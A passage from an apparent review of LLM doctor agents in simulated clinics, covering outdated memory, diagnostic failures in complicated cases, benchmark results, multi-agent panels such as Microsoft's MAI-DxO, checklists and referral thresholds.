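A memory entry can also be correct when the agent stores it but become wrong later. Base models already have this problem. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed as new evidence appeared, and all eight had memorised outdated answers. A doctor agent's memory could correct such answers if its cases were recent, or reinforce them if the cases were old.

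Researchers have studied outdated entries mostly in memories of a single patient's history. *MedCache* (2026) tests agents on the records of 91 patients, which span an average of 5.8 years and contain repeated measurements and observations that no longer apply. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that separates current facts from superseded ones, which the agent consults only when a question requires them. With the same amount of text to work from as other methods, this system did significantly better in six comparisons and significantly worse in none.

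The same separation could help with lessons learned across patients. If a guideline changes, a hospital needs to find every rule based on the old one, including rules that worked well for years. Waiting to delete rules until they produce poor results would be too slow, because the agent would give several patients outdated treatment first.

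## Why diagnosis fails in complicated cases

A doctor agent's accuracy depends heavily on how complicated its cases are, and a case can be complicated in at least five ways:

- The patient has several illnesses at once. A child may have both malaria and pneumonia, and neither explains all the symptoms.
- The disease is rare, or a common disease looks untypical, such as a heart attack without chest pain.
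- Findings are missing or conflict. A scan may look normal although the symptoms point to a stroke.
- The patient can't or won't tell the doctor everything, perhaps because of confusion, a language barrier or embarrassment.
- The condition changes during care, as when leukaemia returns after treatment.

An agent that handles one of these difficulties may still fail at another, so each needs its own evidence. Schmidgall and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly diagnosed only 40% of AgentClinic's geriatric cases, against 68.5% in gynaecology. The low geriatric score can't be explained by old people often having several illnesses, because the cases came from exam questions with a single right answer.

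### Real patients with one abdominal disease

Diagnosis can go wrong in many ways even when a case is uncomplicated. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation built from the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis, and the researchers excluded anyone with more than one of the four. The model read the history of the illness, then requested examination findings, blood tests and scans until it was ready to diagnose.

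Privacy rules kept the records away from commercial models such as GPT-4, so the researchers tested versions of Llama 2, which is now history. With complete files, the three versions that could run a case averaged 59% to 68% across the four diseases. When they had to request the information, they averaged 46% to 55%. The study documents several causes:

- Missing tests. OASST, the most accurate of the three, requested pancreatic enzymes for only 56.5% of patients with pancreatitis, and it diagnosed only 44.1% of those patients correctly.
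- Misread results. Even with the normal range beside each result, the models recognised only 24% to 77% of high values as high.
- Too much information. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on cholecystitis rose by 18.5% when it received the history and scan reports without the other findings.
- The order of information. Rearranging the same findings changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18%.
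- Ignored guidelines. The models rarely recommended removing the damaged part of the colon when diverticulitis had perforated it, even after diagnosing the disease correctly.

The best order of information differed between diseases, so a hospital would have needed to know the diagnosis before choosing the order.

Newer agents have caught up with doctors on cases like these. DxEvolve slightly outscored doctors on 80 Boston patients. Those patients apparently come from Hager and colleagues' study, since the doctors' average score matches that of the four doctors tested there. DxEvolve had the advantage of practising on other patients from the same hospital.

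### Several illnesses at once

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on simulated patients with one to four conditions. A program built each patient by drawing conditions that tend to occur together, merging their findings, and adding one or two unrelated complaints. The doctor model was given a list of candidate diagnoses, was told that the patient might have several, and could ask up to 20 questions. An answer counted as exactly right only if it named every condition and no others.

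The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers for two of the models, with 200 patients in each row.

| Conditions | GPT-5.6, complete file | GPT-5.6, consultation | Gemini-3.8-Flash, complete file | Gemini-3.8-Flash, consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 76% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| 3 | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Part of this fall occurs because the doctor has to find every condition. A doctor who finds each condition 70% of the time would find both conditions in a patient with two 49% of the time, and all the conditions in a patient with four only 24% of the time. But GPT-5.6 also found a smaller share of the conditions when there were more of them. After 20 questions, it had found an average of 1.3 out of two, 1.4 out of three and 1.9 out of four.

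The models also made mistakes with patients who had only one condition, often finding it and then adding others that the patient didn't have. The prompt may encourage this, since it includes an instruction to keep looking after finding one likely diagnosis.

Kesmen and colleagues ran another experiment, with seven respiratory diseases, to separate the effects of bad questions from those of bad reasoning. They paired each patient who had two diseases with a patient who had the same opening complaint but only one of those diseases. GPT-5.6 chose questions from a fixed menu, and a program looked up the answers, so no patient agent could distort them. A decision tree, a simple program that picks each question based on earlier answers, used the same menu. The researchers then gave the answers to either GPT-5.6 or a simple statistical classifier.

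| Source of the facts | Who diagnoses | Exactly right, one disease | Exactly right, two diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's questions | GPT-5.6 | 35.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6's questions | Classifier | 73.8% | 45.8% |
| Decision tree's questions | GPT-5.6 | 47.0% | 23.2% |
| Decision tree's questions | Classifier | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| Complete record | GPT-5.6 | 42.3% | 26.2% |
| Complete record | Classifier | 85.7% | 78.6% |

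GPT-5.6 did badly at both asking questions and making the diagnosis. For patients with two diseases, the classifier was 27 points more accurate with the tree's questions than with GPT-5.6's, although GPT-5.6 nearly always asked 20 questions and the tree averaged fewer than eight. Better questions would have improved GPT-5.6's own diagnoses much less, because it got only 26.2% exactly right even with the complete record.

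The simple programs had an advantage in this comparison, though. They were trained on thousands of patients made by the same generator, so they had learned how its bronchitis cases differ from its viral sore throats. GPT-5.6 had only general medical knowledge to work from.

GPT-5.6 also showed anchoring, the tendency to hold on to a first impression. When a patient had two equally severe illnesses, it found the one behind the opening complaint about twice as often as the other. When the opening complaint included symptoms that both illnesses cause, it found the second illness in 51% of patients, up from 37%, but the share of patients for whom it named both rose only from 27% to 32%. Making it ask more questions after it would have stopped mostly added wrong diagnoses.

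These figures may underestimate the models, because Kesmen and colleagues ran them with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, partly to save money. The patients are also simpler than real ones, because the program mostly added the findings of the diseases together and rejected contradictory combinations. We can therefore learn little from the results about cases where one illness hides another.

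### Rare and untypical cases

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) draws its cases mainly from published case reports, which tend to describe unusual patients. The doctor agent questions and examines the patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, then orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 17% of cases before the tests and 35% after them. When given the complete file, it reached 69%, though some of the published reports may have been in its training data.

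A language model sorted 738 failures by cause. The agent started from an unsuitable hypothesis in 47% of them, closed the case too early in 39%, and ordered inadequate tests in only 12%. Missing tests were the most common cause in AI Hospital, but the two studies define their categories differently.

Other tests on hard cases combine rare diseases with other difficulties. Xie and colleagues report that o1-preview scored 45.5% on AgentClinic's exam cases and 20.0% on its cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, those 120 journal cases centre on images, so the lower score could reflect poor reading of images as well as unusual diseases. Microsoft has since reported much better results on hard cases from the same journal with a more elaborate agent.

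*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) gives examples of both problems. One model suspected a melanoma under a patient's nail and still favoured it after magnified images, an MRI scan and tissue analysis all pointed to a rare benign tumour. Another described cysts and the head of a tapeworm that weren't in the brain images, and diagnosed a tapeworm infection in a patient who had a malformed blood vessel.

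There is less evidence about rare diseases alone. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard on only 30 diseases and 15 hospital cases, and the researchers warn that the hospital notes may have revealed some of the diagnoses. In the more informative experiment by Long, Bao and Wei, GPT-5's accuracy on rare diseases fell by half when it had to consult.

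### How a doctor agent missed a stroke

A transcript from Chiu and colleagues shows several of these failures in one case. The patient is a 63-year-old man with a drooping face and a blood pressure of 212/123. He has a brainstem infarct, meaning a blocked artery has killed some of the tissue there.

1. Onset. The man reports that his symptoms began suddenly three hours ago. Weakness and numbness have moved between the two sides of his face and body.
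2. Other symptoms. He has had difficulty swallowing, and his wife noticed slurred speech.
3. Examination. His face now looks symmetrical and his coordination is normal, but he has reduced feeling in his left arm and leg.
4. Provisional diagnosis. The agent suspects a stroke in the brainstem, with a confidence of 0.7.
5. Scan. The agent notes that an MRI scan would be ideal for detecting a fresh stroke, but orders only a CT scan. It shows old damage and no fresh stroke or bleeding.
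6. Interpretation. The agent now favours a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief blockage that leaves no lasting damage, or a stroke too small to see on the scan.
7. Blood tests. It orders tests for cholesterol, long-term blood sugar and clotting disorders.
8. Final diagnosis. It submits a TIA, again with a confidence of 0.7.

The CT scan at step 5 left the question open because, according to Chiu and colleagues, CT detects only about 41% of strokes in this part of the brain. The decisive mistake came at step 7, when the agent ordered tests that measure the risk of a stroke but can't distinguish a stroke from a TIA. The agent could still have ordered the MRI and reached the correct diagnosis until step 8, when its final answer ended the case.

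The researchers classify the case as one of inadequate investigation, but the agent also misreported information it already had. Its summary after the examination included a severe headache that the man had never reported and coordination problems that the examination had just ruled out. It also stated that he had no loss of feeling in his limbs, although they were still numb three hours after the onset. Numbness lasting that long counts against a TIA, since most TIAs pass within an hour. The agent might have kept its first diagnosis if it had summarised the examination correctly.

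### Answering before the evidence is in

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied early answers by changing only when a model learned the question. The researchers split 1,035 cases, mostly from exam collections, into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. In one version, the question and any answer options came first, with an instruction to wait for enough information. In the other, the question came last. The table shows accuracy on the MedQA cases, excluding those a model left unanswered.

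| Model | Complete case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: last answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

Across the 11 models tested, more than 55% of answers came within the first two turns. GPT-5-mini's first answers were 19 points less accurate than its answers to complete cases, but it corrected nearly all of the extra mistakes as it received more facts. The tendency to guess early comes from the base model, but a doctor agent usually has no chance to correct its guess because it is designed to end the consultation at the first diagnosis.

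Laboratory results that appeared in the early turns were especially likely to make the models answer at once, and accuracy fell by as much as 23.3%. This may be a different problem from Llama 2's sensitivity to order, because Llama 2 had all the information before it answered.

Models also answer when no good answer is available. When Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, five leading models still picked a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. The multiple-choice format encourages models to pick an option, so these rates probably overstate how often they would guess in conversation. On average, the models responded inappropriately to 30% of 861 open-ended health questions and 78% of 191 questions that doctors had written to elicit mistakes.

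### When the case changes during care

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented blood cancer cases in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. Each case had three rounds, covering an outpatient visit, the first week in hospital, and the planning of long-term treatment. A model could request one piece of information per turn, and in each round it had to give a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%.

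The models asked for less and less as the cases went on.

| Round | Requests per case | Share of available information obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visit | 7.5 | 57% |
| Hospital ward | 4.2 | 57% |
| Long-term planning | 1.8 | 26% |

The last round contained the genetic results that often determine the treatment of a blood cancer, and many models never obtained them. Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. More capable models may also request more information, so the correlation doesn't prove that extra requests would have improved a given model's score.

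Braitsch and colleagues also report that early mistakes tended to persist. Of 323 diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right in the first round, 212 (66%) were still not fully right in the third. Of the 307 that were right in the first round, 156 (51%) were no longer fully right in the third. The third round required a more exact answer, and the models often failed to add the genetic subtype or risk group. They rarely switched to the wrong disease.

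That rising standard also weakens the evidence for anchoring, because a model could improve a poor first diagnosis and still not get full marks. The cases followed a fixed script, so they couldn't test whether a doctor agent detects that its own treatment is failing.

### Bias in the doctor or the patient

Schmidgall and colleagues studied bias in AgentClinic by adding instructions to the prompt of the doctor or patient agent. Some of the 23 biases they used were errors of reasoning, such as giving too much weight to a recent case, and others were prejudices, such as distrusting a doctor because of the doctor's sexual orientation.

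GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 48% when the patient had a reasoning error, and by less than two points in the other conditions. Mixtral, a weaker model, fell from 37% to 29% when the doctor had a reasoning error. In some of those consultations, Mixtral fixed on a recent diagnosis and ignored symptoms that the patient mentioned later.

GPT-4's small losses don't show that it is unbiased. It openly refused to act out a gender bias in 25 of 215 conversations, so the experiment partly measures how readily a model plays a prejudiced doctor or patient. Such a test might never reveal a prejudice that the model learned in training.

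Mohamed and colleagues used a more convincing method, keeping the medical facts of each case the same and changing only how the patient expressed them. The doctor agent's accuracy differed by 7 to 8 points between patients with the lowest and highest levels of education, although nobody had told it to treat them differently. These patients still knew all the facts in their files and answered honestly, so the result doesn't cover patients who hide information, such as how much they drink.

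A patient's distrust of the doctor can do harm even when the diagnosis is right. In AgentClinic, patient agents that had already diagnosed themselves rated their confidence in the doctor 4.7 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings come from a language model, but a real patient with so little trust might well not take the treatment.

### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the diagnoses it gives with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. In the study by Chiu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence in the diagnoses it listed rose from 0.45 before the tests to 0.77 after them, but its first choice was exactly right in only 35% of cases. The strict scoring exaggerates this mismatch because it counts close but inexact diagnoses as wrong. More worryingly, all six models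 tended to grow more confident in the diagnoses they kept, whether or not they were correct.

One agent in the study suspected heart failure in a four-week-old girl who was feeding poorly and had trouble breathing. Its examination showed no heart murmur or enlarged liver. A blood test for heart strain and an electrocardiogram were both normal. The agent's confidence in heart failure still rose from 0.7 to 0.9.

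*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes this kind of overconfidence from a failure to withhold an answer. A model may give a diagnosis even when its output expresses doubt about it, because its training favours answering. More accurate confidence figures wouldn't fix that, since the output already shows the doubt.

A doctor who reads the model's reasoning may not notice the mistake either. Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 1,008 pieces of reasoning from the 17 models that showed theirs in full. It rated 91% as high-quality and found errors in 9%. Yet across all 32 models, only 49% of diagnoses in the first round and 42% in the third were fully right. The grader may also have given higher grades to models from its own family, since Claude Opus 4.5 received the highest average grade.

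### Mistakes that belong to the simulation

Some failures reflect the simulated hospital more than the doctor. Schmidgall and colleagues had three physicians diagnose AgentClinic's exam-based cases under the same rules as the models, and the physicians averaged only 54% accuracy. That figure is uncertain by almost 30 points either way, but it suggests that the format itself makes diagnosis harder. GPT-4's accuracy as the doctor also fell from 52% to 46% when Mixtral played the patient.

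A patient agent can also report symptoms that aren't in its file. Before their main experiment, Kesmen and colleagues asked candidate patient models about symptoms that the patient didn't have. The model they chose answered only 83% of about 30 such questions correctly. A false symptom could easily lead a doctor agent to add a wrong diagnosis. False symptoms can't be the main reason for the poor results with two diseases, however, because GPT-5.6 also did badly when a program supplied the answers.

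Missing results are another problem. The agent that suspected heart failure in the baby ordered an echocardiogram, the most useful test of that diagnosis, but the simulation had no result for it. A normal result might have led the agent to reconsider. In the blood cancer cases, 15% of requests were for information that the simulation would not release until a later round, so some of these requests may have been sensible but early.

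The scoring can also hide a failure. In another transcript from Chiu and colleagues, a 28-year-old man has severe pain in his upper abdomen. The agent ranks pancreatitis as the most likely diagnosis and an ulcer second. After blood tests show raised pancreatic enzymes, it diagnoses pancreatitis with complete confidence and closes the case. The man does have pancreatitis, but an ulcer caused it by blocking the outlet of the pancreas. The scoring accepts any one of a patient's correct diagnoses, so the agent probably got full credit despite missing the cause.

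### What newer models do better

Newer models are much better at following the rules of a simulation. The Llama 2 models made a mistake when requesting information once in every two to four patients, while GPT-5.6 made no invalid requests in 336 consultations about respiratory disease.

Newer models also seem better at correcting their initial diagnoses. In the blood cancer cases, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong or incomplete initial diagnoses by the third round. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected only one of 14. These numbers are small, but newer models also scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.51 between release date and score.

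All 32 models scored lowest on listing alternative diagnoses, averaging 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the main diagnosis. A doctor who considers only one disease has little reason to order the test that would reveal another. Braitsch and colleagues caution that these lists are also the most subjective part of the task to score.

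## Measures meant to reduce these failures

Several researchers have let doctor agents consult a colleague when unsure of a diagnosis, as human doctors do. How much this helps seems to depend on whether the colleague can also question the patient.

### Several doctors for one patient

In AI Hospital, Fan and colleagues had two or three doctor agents each independently consult with the same patient, order tests and write a report. In a step called dispute resolution, another model, the Center Agent, then guided the doctors through rounds of discussion in which they identified their disagreements and tried to settle them.

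| Who diagnosed | Diagnosis score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 doctor, in consultation | 29.36 | 0% |
| Two doctors who conferred | 38.06 | 29% |
| Three doctors who conferred | 39.60 | 35% |
| GPT-4 with the complete file | 58.89 | 100% |

The second doctor added 8.7 points. The third added only 1.5, less than the uncertainty of about 2.6 points in GPT-4's own score, so this experiment gives little reason to add a third.

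Discussion may explain only part of the improvement, because the group also had more facts to discuss. The most common cause of GPT-4's complete failures in AI Hospital was not ordering a necessary test. If each of three doctors independently had a 50% chance of ordering that test, at least one would order it 87.5% of the time. Doctors that run on similar models tend to overlook the same things, so the real benefit would be smaller. But the group would get some benefit even if its members only pooled their results without discussing them.

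A single doctor agent can also gain a lot by being thorough. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues led Qwen-Max through set stages, its diagnosis score rose by 17 points, though with a different grader. A cleaner test of whether discussion helps would give one doctor agent the pooled facts from all three consultations and compare its score with the group's.

### A consultant who never meets the patient

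MedEvoEval comes closer to testing advice alone. The doctor agent can call a consultant, a second model that stands in for the specialists at a hospital case meeting. The consultant can offer judgement but no new evidence, because only questions to the patient and test requests reveal new facts.

Zhang ran 100 cases with Qwen-Turbo as the doctor, first without a consultant, then with another Qwen-Turbo as consultant, and then with the stronger Kimi-K2.5. Zhang also repeated the experiment on 100 cases with GLM-5 in both roles. The doctor agent ordered fewer tests when it had a consultant, but no improvement in diagnosis remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, even with the stronger model. Zhang concludes that consultation mainly changes how the agent uses its resources.

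Ordering fewer tests is an advantage only if the omitted tests were unnecessary. The utility score also slightly overstates the benefit of consultation, because it doesn't count a call to the consultant as a turn. In a hospital, that call would use computing power if the consultant is a model, or a specialist's time if it isn't.

A hundred cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit, because a gain of five percentage points would mean only five more correct diagnoses, a difference chance could easily produce or hide. Still, the two experiments fit the explanation that extra doctors help mainly by finding more facts.

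### Agreeing on the wrong answer

A group can also make a diagnosis worse. Suppose three doctors vote, each is right with probability *p*, their mistakes are independent, and those who are wrong all favour the same wrong disease. The majority is then right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three doctors vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single doctor. Voting therefore helps least in the complicated cases that lead people to want a group. It does better if the doctors who are wrong choose different diagnoses, but they can easily all mistake a rare disease for a common one that resembles it.

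Copies of the same base model don't make independent mistakes. Three copies of the agent that missed the stroke in Chiu and colleagues' transcript might all have diagnosed a TIA, and their agreement would have made the wrong diagnosis look more reliable.

Discussion could help if the one doctor who is right persuades the others, or do harm if that doctor switches to a wrong diagnosis. A group's average score can hide both effects. Builders can measure each effect by recording every doctor's diagnosis before and after the discussion, then counting how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong ones became right.

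### One model in five roles

Microsoft's MAI-DxO tries to prevent easy agreement by assigning someone to disagree. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe it as a virtual panel of doctors, although a single language model plays all five:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding.
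- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests that would be just as informative, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

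After debating, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests, or gives a diagnosis if it is certain enough. In one version, it also sees the estimated cost of the tests before ordering them and can cancel some.

In the stroke case, Dr. Challenger's job would have been to point out that the CT scan hadn't ruled out a stroke. *A safety-oriented hypothetico-deductive framework for AI-assisted differential diagnosis* (Ma, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2026) is based on the same principle of forming hypotheses and then looking for evidence against them.

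Nori and colleagues tested the panel on their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The doctor agent first reads two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and too little oxygen in his blood. A gatekeeper model holds the full case and answers only specific requests.

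If the published case doesn't include a requested test, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the case. The researchers first tried answering "Not Available", but this revealed to the doctor agent which lines of inquiry were off track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as possible problems, and judged that none gave away the diagnosis. But the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so its invented results may fit it more neatly than a real patient's would.

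A judge model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a scale from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's care would be largely the same. The program charges $300 for each visit, which covers any number of questions in a row, and takes test prices from an American health system's 2023 list.

| Who diagnosed | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
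| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, the ordinary panel correctly diagnosed about ten more of the 304 cases than the model alone. That gain was not statistically significant, but the 40% fall in cost was. In the setup shown in the last row, several panels worked on each case independently and another panel chose among their answers. This setup's gain over o3 alone was statistically significant. Like the groups in AI Hospital, the independent panels ordered different tests, so together they had more evidence.

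One case shows what the panel is supposed to do. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 focused on a harmful reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. From the first round, the panel considered poisons available in a hospital, and it asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test supported this, and the total cost was $795. Nori and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their system, so it doesn't show how often the panel works this well.

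The cost savings may not require a panel. The prompt for the models working alone tells them to ask enough questions and request enough tests to reach a diagnosis. It doesn't mention money, so it gives them no reason to economise. For a fairer comparison, the researchers could have used a single prompt, without separate roles, that told o3 what tests cost and asked it to consider alternatives.

The judge also ran on o3, so it could have favoured diagnoses from a panel using the same model. Physicians graded 56 of the most accurate panel's diagnoses and 56 made by human doctors. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 for the panel's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. The judge was stricter than the physicians in four of the five disagreements, so the check gives no sign that it favoured the panel.

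### The comparison with human doctors

Microsoft's early publicity relied on a comparison with 21 doctors, who got 19.9% of diagnoses right, with the best reaching 41%. Seventeen of the doctors were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked alone on the 56 most recent cases, without search engines, textbooks or language models. Nori and colleagues banned these mainly because a search could have turned up the published answer, but doctors routinely look things up in practice.

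*Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026, with GPT-5 as the base model and a fairer comparison. According to a Russian news report on the paper, *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026), the panel correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 journal cases, while doctors scored 22.3% without reference works and 36.1% with reference works and the internet. Looking things up seems to raise doctors' scores by about 14 percentage points on cases like these.

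The doctors' disadvantage shrinks on less exotic patients. On 325 cases from emergency departments, the panel got 80.3% right and the doctors 46.8%.

Both comparisons still use general practitioners, hospital generalists and emergency doctors who worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally send its most puzzling patients to a specialist or a team. The panel worked from prepared text and didn't have to examine anyone, interpret an image or deal with a patient who gave incomplete answers. Antipov also notes that all 15 researchers work for Microsoft and own shares in it, and that nobody has yet repeated the study independently.

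SDBench's journal cases don't adequately test two situations that cause problems elsewhere. None of the patients is healthy, so the benchmark can't measure how often the panel would find a disease in someone who has none. It also provides little evidence about patients with several unrelated illnesses. Dr. Hypothesis ranks diagnoses as competing explanations, and the judge marks an answer as wrong if it adds an unrelated disease to the right one. An agent tuned to this test would learn to commit to a single explanation, which is what made GPT-5.6 overlook second illnesses in the experiments by Kesmen and colleagues.

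### What a stronger model leaves for the panel to do

GPT-5 working alone got 78.9% of the journal cases right, so the panel added 4.3 points, or about 13 patients. The panel led the doctors with reference works by 47 points, and more than nine-tenths of that lead came from the base model. Сизов's Ukrainian report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026), also attributes much of the improvement to stronger base models, and says GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), the panel's gains in emergency cases were limited.

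The panel helped weaker models more. In the 2025 experiments, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and the increase was statistically significant for all except o3 and o4-mini. Nori and colleagues suggest that the roles give a weak model structure it would otherwise lack. A hospital that has to run a small model on its own machines might therefore benefit more from a panel than one with access to the best model.

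For a strong model, the better argument for the panel is its control over spending. Antipov gives the results for GPT-5 with three budgets:

| GPT-5 panel | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| Tighter budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Tightest budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |

Without a budget, the panel cost more per case than the doctors, who spent $4,725. With the tightest budget, it cost about a quarter as much as the doctors and was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5 alone. Removing the tighter budget would have produced about seven more correct diagnoses among the 304 patients for an extra $970,000 in total, or nearly $140,000 per additional correct diagnosis. That could be worth paying to diagnose a treatable cancer, but not a condition that would have cleared up anyway. The prices also leave out pain, delay and the risks of the tests.

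A newer base model isn't always a better doctor. In AgentClinic, Schmidgall and colleagues changed only the doctor model, and accuracy ranged from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 62.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 34.2%, below the older GPT-4 at 51.6%. These models are now outdated, but the result is a good reason to rerun the whole simulation before changing the model in a working system. On SDBench, GPT-5 alone scored 78.9%, hardly better than the 78.6% o3 had scored a year earlier, although the researchers may have changed details of the test in between.

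Better models still have a weakness that the panel addresses. Rao and colleagues at Harvard found that current models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the alternatives, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Braitsch and colleagues found the same in blood cancer cases. A builder can use a single prompt to make a model write down three candidate diagnoses and argue against the first. Developers can also train a single model to manage the diagnostic sequence itself, as *DxDirector* does for cases that begin with only a vague complaint.

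### Making the agent finish a checklist

Dr. Checklist mostly checks the form of the panel's requests, whereas a clinical checklist would make the doctor agent cover certain questions or tests before giving a diagnosis. For example, a rule for suspected strokes might require a test that can detect a fresh stroke before the agent could diagnose a TIA. The agent in the stroke case had already noted that an MRI scan would be ideal, so the rule would only have made it act on that note.

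The best evidence for this approach comes from experiments that gave an agent a fixed order of steps to follow. The largest gain was Qwen-Max's 17 points in AI Hospital. GPT-5.6 also made better diagnoses when the questions came from Kesmen and colleagues' decision tree than when it chose its own, even with fewer than half as many questions.

A long checklist can do harm, since forcing GPT-5.6 to ask more questions mostly led it to add wrong diagnoses. A useful checklist therefore has to specify the facts that would change the decision, which differ between a headache and a swollen leg. Someone must also choose the checklist based on the patient's first complaint, before the agent knows what is wrong. A checklist for chest pain won't help with a heart attack that causes only nausea.

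### Letting the agent refer the patient

A doctor agent that can't reach a safe diagnosis could abstain and send the patient to a human. Suppose a right diagnosis is worth 1, a wrong one costs *L*, and a referral costs *r*. If the agent's chance of being right is *p*, diagnosing is better than referring when

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > −*r*, or *p* > (*L* − *r*)/(*L* + 1).

If the penalty is 4 for a mistake and 0.5 for a referral, the agent should diagnose only when *p* is above 0.7. A more dangerous disease raises the threshold, and a long wait for a specialist lowers it.

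The rule depends on knowing *p*, and an agent's stated confidence is a poor estimate of it. In Chiu and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average confidence of 77%, but its first choice was exactly right in only 35% of cases. An agent like this would often exceed the threshold of 0.7 and make a diagnosis. With a 35% chance of being right, the expected result is 0.35 − 4 × 0.65 = −2.25, far worse than the −0.5 for a referral. MAI-DxO's panel has the same problem if it is overconfident, because it also decides when to stop based on how certain it is.

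Builders can partly correct an agent's overconfidence by checking past cases. If the agent was right in only 40% of the cases where it claimed 77% confidence, the program can treat 77% as 40%. But this works only if the agent is usually more confident when it is right, and the models in that study tended to grow more confident in whatever diagnosis they kept. Disagreement between agents may be a better sign of error. A program could run three doctor agents separately and refer the patient whenever their diagnoses differ, instead of making them confer until they agree. It would still miss mistakes that all three make.

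Too much caution is also a failure, and hedging was the most common error in the failed consultations that Mohamed and colleagues reviewed. A prompt that only urges the agent to refer when in doubt could make it hedge more.

Most simulated hospitals can't measure the trade-off because they give no credit for a good referral. AI Hospital, MedEvoEval and SDBench all require a diagnosis at the end, so an agent that refers a baffling patient scores no better than one that guesses wrong. Asclepius also grades where the agent sends the patient next. The other systems could add referral as an action with a penalty, then report how many patients the agent kept and how accurately it diagnosed them.

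Suppose an agent would diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly if it had to answer every time. Given the option to refer, it keeps 60 patients and diagnoses 54 of them correctly. Its accuracy on the patients it keeps is 90%, and its mistakes fall from 30 to 6, but it refers 40 patients, including 16 it would have diagnosed correctly. A hospital with enough specialists might welcome this trade-off, but a rural clinic might not be able to manage so many referrals.

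The benefit also depends on who receives the patient. The generalists in Microsoft's study got 36.1% of the journal cases right with access to reference works, so referring those patients to them would usually have replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one. Specialists or a hospital team might have done much better, but the study didn't include them.

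## From simulation to doctors and real clinics

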